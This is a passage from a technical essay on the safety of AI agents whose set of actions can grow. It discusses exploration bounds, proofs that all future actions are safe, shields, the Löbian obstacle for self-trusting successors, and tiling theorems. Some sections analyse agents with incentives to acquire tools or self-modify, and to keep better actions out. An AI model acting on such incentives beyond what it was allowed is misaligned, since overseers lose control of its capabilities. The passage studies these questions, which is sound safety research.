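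URMAX, the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues, initially treats anything it has not tried as if it gave the highest possible reward, which encourages exploration. In each state, it explores until the discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 states, a δ of 5% and a constant discovery probability of 1%, this takes 669 attempts per state. With D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the sum never exceeds 0.65, far below the required 6.7.

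After enough attempts, URMAX assigns exploration in that state a reward of minus infinity, so the agent stops exploring there. If the agent does not know N or the highest reward, the algorithm restarts with larger and larger guesses. The guarantee covers only the fixed set A of actions in the underlying MDP. If someone adds an action after the agent has finished exploring, 669 failed attempts are no evidence about the new action.

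### Not knowing how many actions remain

URMAX does not need to know how many actions there are. Its guarantee assumes that having more undiscovered actions never makes it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which having more does make it harder, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). The agent can only explore at first, and it faces one of infinitely many problems. The first problem has one action, with reward 1; the second has two, with rewards 1 and 2; and so on.

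If j actions remain undiscovered, the chance of failing to find one in t explorations is j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 10 actions can explore 190 times, which leaves at most a 10/200, or 5%, chance of missing all that remain. Without such a limit, 190 failures are weak evidence that nothing remains, because they would happen 90% of the time if 1,710 actions were still undiscovered. The agent may then end up with an arbitrarily small share of the best possible reward, no matter how long it explores. A designer who cannot put any limit on an agent's future actions therefore cannot tell it how many explorations are enough.

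In an earlier logic by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, an agent could know that there were facts it was unaware of, but it could not be uncertain whether there were any. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo 2009) removes this limitation by giving each possible world its own language, much as potentialists give each stage its own domain.

Outside help can make up for a poor search. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) give the agent a cooperative expert who knows the true MDP and never makes mistakes. If the agent performs badly enough, the expert tells it about a better action, which may be new to it. Together with other kinds of advice, this guarantees that the agent's behaviour becomes near-optimal. But the true set of actions is again fixed, and no expert can have infallible knowledge of tools that people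 haven't invented yet.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the actions fixed and let the agent discover unknown states. Their guarantee assumes a "homeland condition" that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. The algorithm therefore gives each newly discovered state the average value of the known states until it learns more. A similar condition for actions would make an endless supply of new actions much less troubling, but it would also remove most of the reason to look for them.

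### When new actions resemble old ones

In the lifelong MDP of Chandak and colleagues, the assumption that nearby actions have similar effects limits how much an agent can lose by not yet having every possible action. They compare the best policy that uses only the actions so far with a hypothetical policy that can use every possible action, and show that the loss is at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)²

Here ρ is the constant in the smoothness condition, R is the largest absolute value of a reward, and ε measures how well the available actions cover the space. The proof replaces each action of the ideal policy with the nearest available one. Each replacement changes the probabilities of the next states by at most ρε in total, and the rest of the formula adds up the effects of these changes over time.

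With γ = 0.9, ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, values reach 10 and the loss is at most 0.9. This guarantee is useful, but it weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. If γ rises to 0.99, values reach 100 and the bound on the loss rises to 99.

The paper's definition of ε needs correcting. It sets ε to the largest distance from any available action to the nearest available action. Read literally, this is always zero, because each action is at distance zero from itself. Even if we exclude each action from its own comparison, ε measures only how close the agent's actions are to one another.

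The agent's loss can exceed the limit given by the formula. For example, let the possible actions be the points from 0 to 1 on a line. Action e leads to a state with reward 1 with probability e/2, and otherwise to a state with reward 0. This satisfies the smoothness condition with ρ = 1. Suppose the agent has only the actions at 0 and 0.01. They are 0.01 apart, so the formula would limit the loss to 0.9. But starting in the state with reward 0, always taking the best possible action, 1, is worth 4.5, and always taking the agent's best action, 0.01, is worth 0.045, so the actual loss is 4.455.

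The theorem holds if ε is instead defined as the largest distance from any *possible* action to the nearest available one, which is 0.99 in this example. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) repeats the original definition. The correction matters for an agent with an open domain because the right ε depends on the actions still missing, so nobody can calculate it by inspecting the actions the agent has.

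Chandak and colleagues also conclude that the loss tends to zero as batches keep arriving, if each batch could contain actions from any part of the space. Their proof assumes that the new actions are independent draws from a single distribution. Without that assumption, the chance that a batch reaches some distant region could shrink as in Halpern's example. If that chance is 1/(k + 1)² for the k-th batch, and the batches are independent, there is a 50% chance that no batch ever reaches the region.

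Without the smoothness assumption, the best of the missing actions could be arbitrarily different from everything the agent has, and no measure of coverage would limit the loss. In a bandit setting, *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025) also relies on similarity, which can make an endless stream of arms manageable. If a new arm's average reward is very close to those of arms the algorithm has already distinguished, the algorithm does not need to examine the new arm further.

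Chandak and colleagues tested their approach in a maze with 256 actions and on two recommendation tasks with 1,498 and 1,843 actions. They released each set of actions in five successive parts. The learned policy first chooses a point in an estimated space of actions and then converts it into an available action, so most of the policy can stay the same when new actions arrive. The better of two versions performed almost twice as well as either starting afresh or adding new actions to the old policy. The smoothness assumption could fail for a new payment account or upload tool.

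### Recent successors

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, compare actions by their outcomes instead of their descriptions. They consider two MDPs that differ only in their actions and prove that the best achievable values differ by at most

(L_r + γL_V) / (1 − γ) × B

In each state, we measure the distance from every distribution over next states that one set of actions can produce to the nearest one that the other set can produce, and vice versa. B is the largest of these distances over all states. The constants L_r and L_V limit how quickly rewards and values can change.

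The two directions avoid the mistake in the earlier definition of ε. If an agent gains actions and loses none, B measures how far the new outcomes can lie from the old ones. A new tool that does the same thing as an old one does not increase B, even if its code is very different. Sun and colleagues developed the idea for robots, which can often use quite different movements to push an object in the same way. Their robot learned eight actions from ten minutes of demonstrations and used them to complete all 30 physical trials.

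This bound also relies on smoothness, meaning that similar states must have similar values. This requirement can fail when safety matters. Publishing one extra line of text may barely change a computer's state, but the result can be much worse if the line contains a password.

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that lose actions as well as gain them, as when a robot hand loses a finger. It points out that a policy that is best for the union of all the action sets may not be best for each set, and that finding such a policy would require knowing all the sets beforehand. This is a practical reason not to treat the best action overall as the best action now. The paper's action sets are finite, and an action has the same effects in every set that contains it.

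Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* by giving the agent no list of actions. A neural network generates sequences of bytes, a decoder turns them into values such as numbers or lists, and the environment accepts or rejects each value. Starting from the same setup, agents learned three tasks separately. In later tests, they reached a goal on a grid in 50 of 60 attempts, unlocked a door and reached a goal in 36 of 60, and balanced a pole in 29 of 60.

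These agents still have a fixed domain, because each sequence is at most 64 bytes long. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ sequences of exactly 64 bytes. Before training, the network chooses each byte with equal probability, so learning makes useful sequences more likely but adds no new ones. The models of Halpern and of Chandak also have fixed domains, so their guarantees concern how well an agent can explore or approximate a given totality, which the fixed-domain reading assumes. They do not cover an agent whose possible actions are open.

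### A reason to acquire more actions

An agent told to maximize over future actions may gain a reason to enlarge its action domain. None of these papers tests this argument.

An ordinary objective can already provide such a reason. In the single-state world with rewards of 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the better action was worth 20. Now add an "install" action that earns nothing for one step but then makes available an action with a reward of 3. Installing is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the agent should install. This requires only that the agent can install something and takes the consequences into account.

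Asking for the best of all future actions can give an agent an endless incentive to grow. Suppose the agent that chains letters needs one step to reach each new stage, and will perform one action and then stop. Without discounting, waiting for another stage is always better, so the agent has no best time to act. With a discount factor of 0.9, acting after one, two, three or four stages is worth 0.45, 0.61, 0.64 or 0.62, so it should stop after three. If the agent doesn't discount but only needs to be within 0.1 of the value of any later action, it can stop at stage 4. Discounting, near-best targets and thresholds all end the growth in this example, but the agent still has a reason to start growing.

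A designer could try to remove that reason by having the agent calculate values as if its list of actions will never change. "Install" is then worth only 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the agent stays with its present actions. But the agent will also misjudge choices whose value depends on future tools, as in the example of the two jobs.

An incentive arguably matters only if the agent can act on it. In Chandak's model it cannot, because new actions arrive through an external process that the agent doesn't influence. In Halpern's, the agent can explore, but it only finds actions that already exist. An agent that can write programs or install software has more control, but a reason to acquire tools may still not lead it to acquire many, particularly if people have to approve each one.

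Minimizing regret against the best available action can create the opposite incentive, to keep good new actions out. Once an agent has learned which of its actions is best and always takes it, its regret stops growing. If a better action arrives, regret grows again until the agent discovers the improvement. In the bandit models, the agent can't act on this incentive because it does not control which arms arrive. A designer who applies the same standard to an agent that installs its own tools would have to take the choice of tools away from the agent, or count as regret the rewards it gives up by refusing them.

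## Whether a claim about all future actions can be proved

A designer can write □∀a Safe(a) without knowing which actions the agent will have, but the rule is of little use unless someone can show that it is true. A tester can refute it by finding one unsafe action but cannot prove it by examining safe ones, because the agent keeps making new actions. A proof therefore has to cover all the actions without checking each one.

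### Induction over stages

The guarded agent can read the private file (r), write in the log (w) and send what is in working memory (s). Its sending tool does nothing if an r has already run in the same action. Showing that these three basic actions are safe does not prove that every chain of them is safe, because the safety of two actions does not by itself imply the safety of their chain. In the unprotected agent, for example, r and s are each safe, but rs leaks. The proof needs a stronger property that also describes what an action leaves behind for the next one in the chain.

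Suppose the guard uses a flag. Running r switches it on, and it goes off only when the whole action ends and the working memory empties. Call the agent's condition *secure* if its memory contains nothing private or the flag is on. Call an action *good* if, whenever it starts in a secure condition, it sends nothing private and leaves the agent in a secure condition. The proof has five steps:

1. r is good, because it sends nothing and switches the flag on.
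2. w is good, because it sends nothing and changes neither the memory nor the flag.
3. s is good. If the flag is on, s does nothing. If the flag is off and the condition is secure, the memory contains nothing private, so the message is harmless.
4. If x and y are good, so is the chain xy. Starting from a secure condition, x sends nothing private and leaves a secure condition. Then y starts from that condition, so it also sends nothing private and leaves a secure condition.
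5. Every good action is safe, because each action starts with an empty memory, which is a secure condition.

All the actions at stage 0 are good, and each later stage contains only earlier actions and chains of two earlier actions. So every action at every stage that chaining can reach is good, and therefore safe. These few checks cover the 9,840 actions at stage 3 and all the longer actions at later stages.

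The same attempt fails at step 1 for the unprotected agent. Without a flag, "secure" means only that the memory contains nothing private. Step 1 is then false, because r leaves the file in memory even though it sends nothing.

A new way of combining actions requires a new step in the proof. Suppose the agent can also run two actions at once, with a shared memory that empties when both have finished. Step 4 does not cover this case, because it applies only when y starts after x has ended. If the two actions share one flag, the proof is easy to repair, since each letter keeps a secure condition secure whatever order they run in. If each action has its own flag, the claim is false, because one action can read the file into memory and the other, whose flag is off, can send it.

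Induction also presupposes that every action is either basic or generated by the listed means. Crosilla and Linnebo (2023) explain the corresponding point about numbers in *Weyl and two kinds of potential domains*. We generate the natural numbers by repeatedly taking the next number, but that operation alone does not determine which things are numbers. We also need a closure condition, that nothing is a number unless we can reach it in this way. The axiom of induction expresses this condition, and Weyl thought that a form of intuition justified it.

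Nobody has a comparable intuition about the actions of an office assistant. Closure for an agent is a factual claim about its program and its maintainers, and adding a new basic action, such as u, which uploads a file directly from the disk, would make it false. The proof above therefore proves □ᴳ∀a Safe(a), which concerns the actions that present means can produce. It proves the stronger □ᴰ∀a Safe(a) only if it is settled that no other means will arise.

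Step 4 is itself a claim about all actions, since x and y may be any good actions, including ones that do not exist yet. We proved it from what it means to chain one action to another, not by examining pairs of actions.

### Proof from what it is to be an action

*Generality explained* (Linnebo 2021) distinguishes two ways to explain what makes a universal statement true. If every student of a certain teacher was born on a Monday, an instance-based explanation lists the students and gives the day of the week on which each was born. "Every whale is a mammal" also has a generic explanation, which mentions no particular whale. It is true because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale. In the paper on strict potentialism, Linnebo calls generality of this second kind "non-instantial".

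The distinction matters most when not all the instances are available. If the future is open, nothing yet determines which whales will exist in ten years, so no list of whales can explain why all whales, including future ones, are mammals. A generic explanation still works because it does not depend on which whales come to exist.

Linnebo makes this precise with a theory of states, which are parts of the world, or pieces of information about it, that can make statements true. Combining two states gives a state with the information of both. A state X makes "every a is φ" true if and only if, for every state Y and every object a whose existence Y establishes, X and Y together make "a is φ" true. So X does not need to contain information about every object in advance, as long as it is enough to make "a is φ" true once a's existence is established.

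We can apply this test to the agent. Let X be the fact that r, w and s are all harmless. If Y introduces the upload action u, X and Y together do not make u safe, so X does not make "every action is safe" true. Now let X be the fact that all data leaving the machine pass through a gateway that reliably removes anything private. If Y introduces u, or an action nobody has thought of, X and Y together do make the new action safe. We can show this without listing the actions or the means of making them.

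A list can also support a general claim if something guarantees that the list is complete. Linnebo calls a state that guarantees this a totality state, and gives the example of an office that contains one person and nobody else. For an agent, a permanently locked catalog of tools would be a totality state. The inductive proof combines these elements. It treats r, w and s one at a time, relies on the nature of chaining for step 4, and needs a totality state to exclude other sources of actions.

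The generic proof relies on a premise that is easy to overlook, that all data pass through the gateway. Suppose X is this fact and Y introduces a modem that bypasses the gateway. X and Y contradict each other, so Linnebo's theory counts their combination as making every statement true. X implies only that no such modem exists, not that the modem would be harmless. If someone installs one, the premise is false and the proof no longer applies. The designer could keep the rule true as worded by defining an "action" as something that goes through the gateway, but the modem would then leak the file without performing an "action".

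Linnebo's examples are safer in this respect, because nobody can make a whale that is not a mammal. What counts as an agent's action, however, depends partly on hardware and software that people can change. A designer who uses a generic proof must therefore choose a feature that is hard to change and protect it. One gateway may be easier to protect than a growing catalog, which seems to me the main practical advantage of this kind of proof.

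Some true safety claims have no generic proof. Suppose every student in a class happened to be born on a Monday. No general fact about the teacher or the students explains why. Likewise, every tool an agent ever installs might happen to be harmless, each for a different reason, and nobody could have proved beforehand that they all would be.

Linnebo asks what makes general statements true, not what evidence we could have for them, and the argument does not rely on the controversial view that truth depends on proof. Using the distinction to classify proofs goes further than this argument, but it seems reasonable, since a proof that relies only on general facts about chaining or the gateway will still apply when new actions appear, as long as those facts still hold.

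### Every future step or every future action

Many formal guarantees for agents cover an unlimited future but only a fixed set of actions. One example is the shield, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2017. A shield is a program that prevents a learning agent from choosing unsafe actions. It either gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step or checks the agent's choices and replaces any unsafe one.

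Engineers build a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In outline, the computation starts with all states that the rule allows. It then deletes every state in which no action is certain to keep the agent among the remaining states, and repeats this until there is nothing more to delete. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent within that set. If the model is correct and the agent starts in one of these states, the agent will never break the rule, whatever it learns and however long it runs.

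We can treat each letter of the running example as one step, with the states "nothing read", "file read" and "leaked". The shield permits all three letters in the first state and removes s in the second. These two rules cover every future step. But if someone installs the publishing tool p, the model has no entry for it, and the engineers must recompute the shield.

Withdrawing a tool can also invalidate a shield. If an operator removes the only safe action in a state, the computation would now delete that state, and perhaps others from which the agent cannot be certain of avoiding it.

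Recent work on agents with changing tools extends such guarantees, but not to every kind of tool. Spera's calculation quantifies over a finite list of capabilities, and Liu's theorem quantifies over actions that the system has already blocked. *LEANGUARD* rejects calls with missing data, which is closer to a generic guarantee because it can stop a tool that nobody has described, provided that the tool's calls go through the check.

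### An agent that has to trust its successor

An agent may itself need to prove a claim about all future actions. If it can write a successor program and hand its work over to that program, it must first establish that the successor will act well, even though the successor may do things that the original agent could not.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, much as the same tile repeats across a floor. Research on tiling began with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Their agents reason in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic with additional axioms about the world. Let OK(b) mean that if the agent performs action b, it will achieve its goal. Under the basic rule, the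 agent performs b only if it has found a proof of OK(b) in T.

Such an agent might consider building a successor that follows the same rule. Building it is also an action, so the parent must first prove that doing so will achieve the goal. If the parent could predict each of the successor's actions, it could prove OK(b) for each one, but then the successor would be no better than the parent at finding good actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot foresee. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noticed that an author cannot predict exactly what a character much smarter than the author would do.

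The parent thus has to reason about all the successor's actions at once. It has a promising generic argument. By design, the successor performs an action only when it has a proof:

∀b (Performs(b) → Prov(OK(b)))

Here Prov(φ) means that φ has a proof in T. (Logicians often write □ for this too, but here □ continues to mean "at every accessible stage".) The parent would like to conclude that every action the successor performs will achieve the goal:

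∀b (Performs(b) → OK(b))

The parent could get from the first formula to the second by using the principle that whatever T proves is true, at least for statements of the form OK(b). But by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proved this principle for those statements, it would also prove OK(b) for every b, whether or not OK(b) is true.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory with a computable list of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic or an extension of it. Löb's theorem says:

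If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if φ has a proof, φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The argument uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- (b) T proves that if an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- (c) T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

It also uses a method of Gödel's for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ). Roughly, L means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". T can then prove each of the following lines:

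1. L → (Prov(L) → φ), from the construction of L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)), from line 1 by (a).
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), from line 3 by (b).
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by (c).
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from lines 4 and 5.

Now suppose T also proves Prov(φ) → φ. The proof continues:

7. Prov(L) → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because line 7 is what L is equivalent to.
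9. Prov(L), from line 8 by (a).
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The parent faces a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose T proved ∀b (Prov(OK(b)) → OK(b)). Then for each particular action b, T would prove Prov(OK(b)) → OK(b), and by Löb's theorem it would prove OK(b). The parent could therefore prove that every action achieves the goal, including the most harmful ones, and its rule would no longer exclude anything.

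If the successor shows the parent a proof of OK(b), the parent can follow the steps and accept the conclusion. The difficulty arises when the parent must endorse all the successor's proofs before seeing them. Rechecking each new action avoids this problem, but an agent that wants to hand over its work cannot stop to inspect every action.

The obstacle also does not affect every successor. If the successor is the guarded agent, the parent can use the induction above, which depends on how the flag works and not on what the successor proves. If the successor tests each chain by looking for an r before an s, the parent can prove that test reliable. Löb's theorem applies when the test is "has any proof in T", because the parent would then have to prove its own theory reliable. A successor with a simpler test is easier to trust, but it must reject good actions whose safety only a harder proof could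 establish.

### Ways around the obstacle

One response is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ together with the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T. But each successor must be at a lower level, so if the first agent uses T₅, the sixth has only T and cannot trust a successor in this way. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because an agent at the first infinite level, which comes after T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, still has to choose a finite level for its successor.

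Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes two constructions that avoid this decline. In one, each theory in an endless series trusts the next under a condition. For example, theory n trusts theory n + 1 if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If set theory is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so every theory trusts the next. But the theories can remain consistent only because they cannot prove that the condition always holds. In fact, the first theory proves that the condition fails for some n, and so proves the false statement that set theory is inconsistent.

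The other construction adds a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. If k is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about k, the agent may infer the same statement about k − 1. Each act of trust lowers k by one. Someone outside the system can show that k may be arbitrarily large, so the agents can be safe for any given number of steps, but the agents cannot express what k measures. Both constructions show that trust between theories of equal strength is possible, but neither provides beliefs a designer would want a real agent to have.

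In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reliable reasoning about successors more intelligent than the reasoner "Vingean reflection". They argued that the usual model of an expected utility maximizer does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because it works out the consequences of every possible action in detail. They considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but regarded such proofs as the best formal model then available for reasoning abstractly about a successor.

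### Proving properties of the whole system

Abram Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach. He thinks it is better to try to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to try to prove a safety predicate for all actions. This would include proving that the properties tile, under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and some examination of what happens when those assumptions are not quite true. He also prefers to describe agents as maximizing expected value. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities.

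*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, develops this alternative. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust in this sense always depends on a specified range of possible modifications.

Many ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that decides at that point will refuse. Before the toss, that same agent would prefer to turn itself into one that pays.

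Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by recommending the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. For this version, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its future responses at once, so it never has to trust a later choice that it cannot predict.

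Another version of UDT chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and doesn't remember its first choice when making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to having pressed red the first time, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better if q is above 2/3. Such an agent would benefit from a modification that made it choose green both times.

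The main theorem therefore assumes that the agent has no coordination problems of this kind. It also assumes that each self-modification forces exactly one other choice and cannot force further self-modifications. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Modifying itself to make a certain later choice is worth the same to the agent as leaving itself alone and making that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action without self-modification and a later choice.
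3. That combination is worth no more than taking the best such present action and leaving the later choice to the agent's ordinary decision rule.
4. The agent knows that it will follow this rule, so modifying itself has no advantage.

Step 3 depends on the assumption Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know which later choice its rule will produce, but it must not underestimate how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the agent underestimate the value of the later choice by up to ε. A self-modifying action can then seem better than the alternatives by at most ε, because the rest of the proof does not amplify the error. The incentive to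 self-modify disappears only if ε shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all possible self-modifications together.

### Where the quantifier goes

Demski's proposal removes one demanding use of "all actions", because a designer no longer has to prove that every action the agent could perform is safe. Harmful actions may exist as long as the agent does not choose them. This resembles the earlier version of the rule that replaced Available(a) with "the agent runs a". The theorem concerns only the agent's motives. It implies that the agent will not want to remove a good decision rule, but someone still has to show that the rule is good.

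But the theorem itself is a claim about all self-modifying actions, namely that none is strictly better than the alternatives. These actions all belong to a set A given in the problem description. Demski and colleagues tell the reader to "think of the initial set of actions as fixed" and to treat some of its members as self-modifying. In their model, a modification changes which member of A the agent chooses after some observation. It adds nothing to A, so the theorem in effect uses the fixed-domain reading.

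For the agent that could install a better tool, always taking the best present action was worth 20, while installing the tool and then using it was worth 27. If we count the installation as a self-modification, the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent can do the same things without the modification, and this agent cannot.

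A designer could put the new tool's action in A from the start and make it available only after the installation. Installing the tool would then be an ordinary action, and the theorem might apply. But the designer would have to know about the tool. If A can grow in ways that nobody has specified, the theorem's assumptions have to hold at every accessible stage, and the conclusion becomes:

□∀a (SelfModifying(a) → the agent does not strictly prefer a)

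Demski's proposal still requires a universal claim, but about what an agent would choose rather than everything it could do. This may still be worthwhile, because such a claim can be easier to prove. The designer would need either an induction showing that each way of gaining actions preserves the assumptions, or a generic argument from the decision rule. Demski and colleagues attempt neither, and they say that tiling theorems are still a long way from offering significant practical advice.

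The question about later stages also arises for probabilistic claims. Suppose each stage of development has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious failure. That may be acceptable for one stage, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 stages is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the stages continue. If the chance is instead 1% at the first stage and halves at each later one, the total chance of failure cannot exceed 2%, however many stages there are. A designer who wants to keep the total risk small therefore has to show that the risk is low enough at every stage, including those at which the agent has actions that nobody has yet described.
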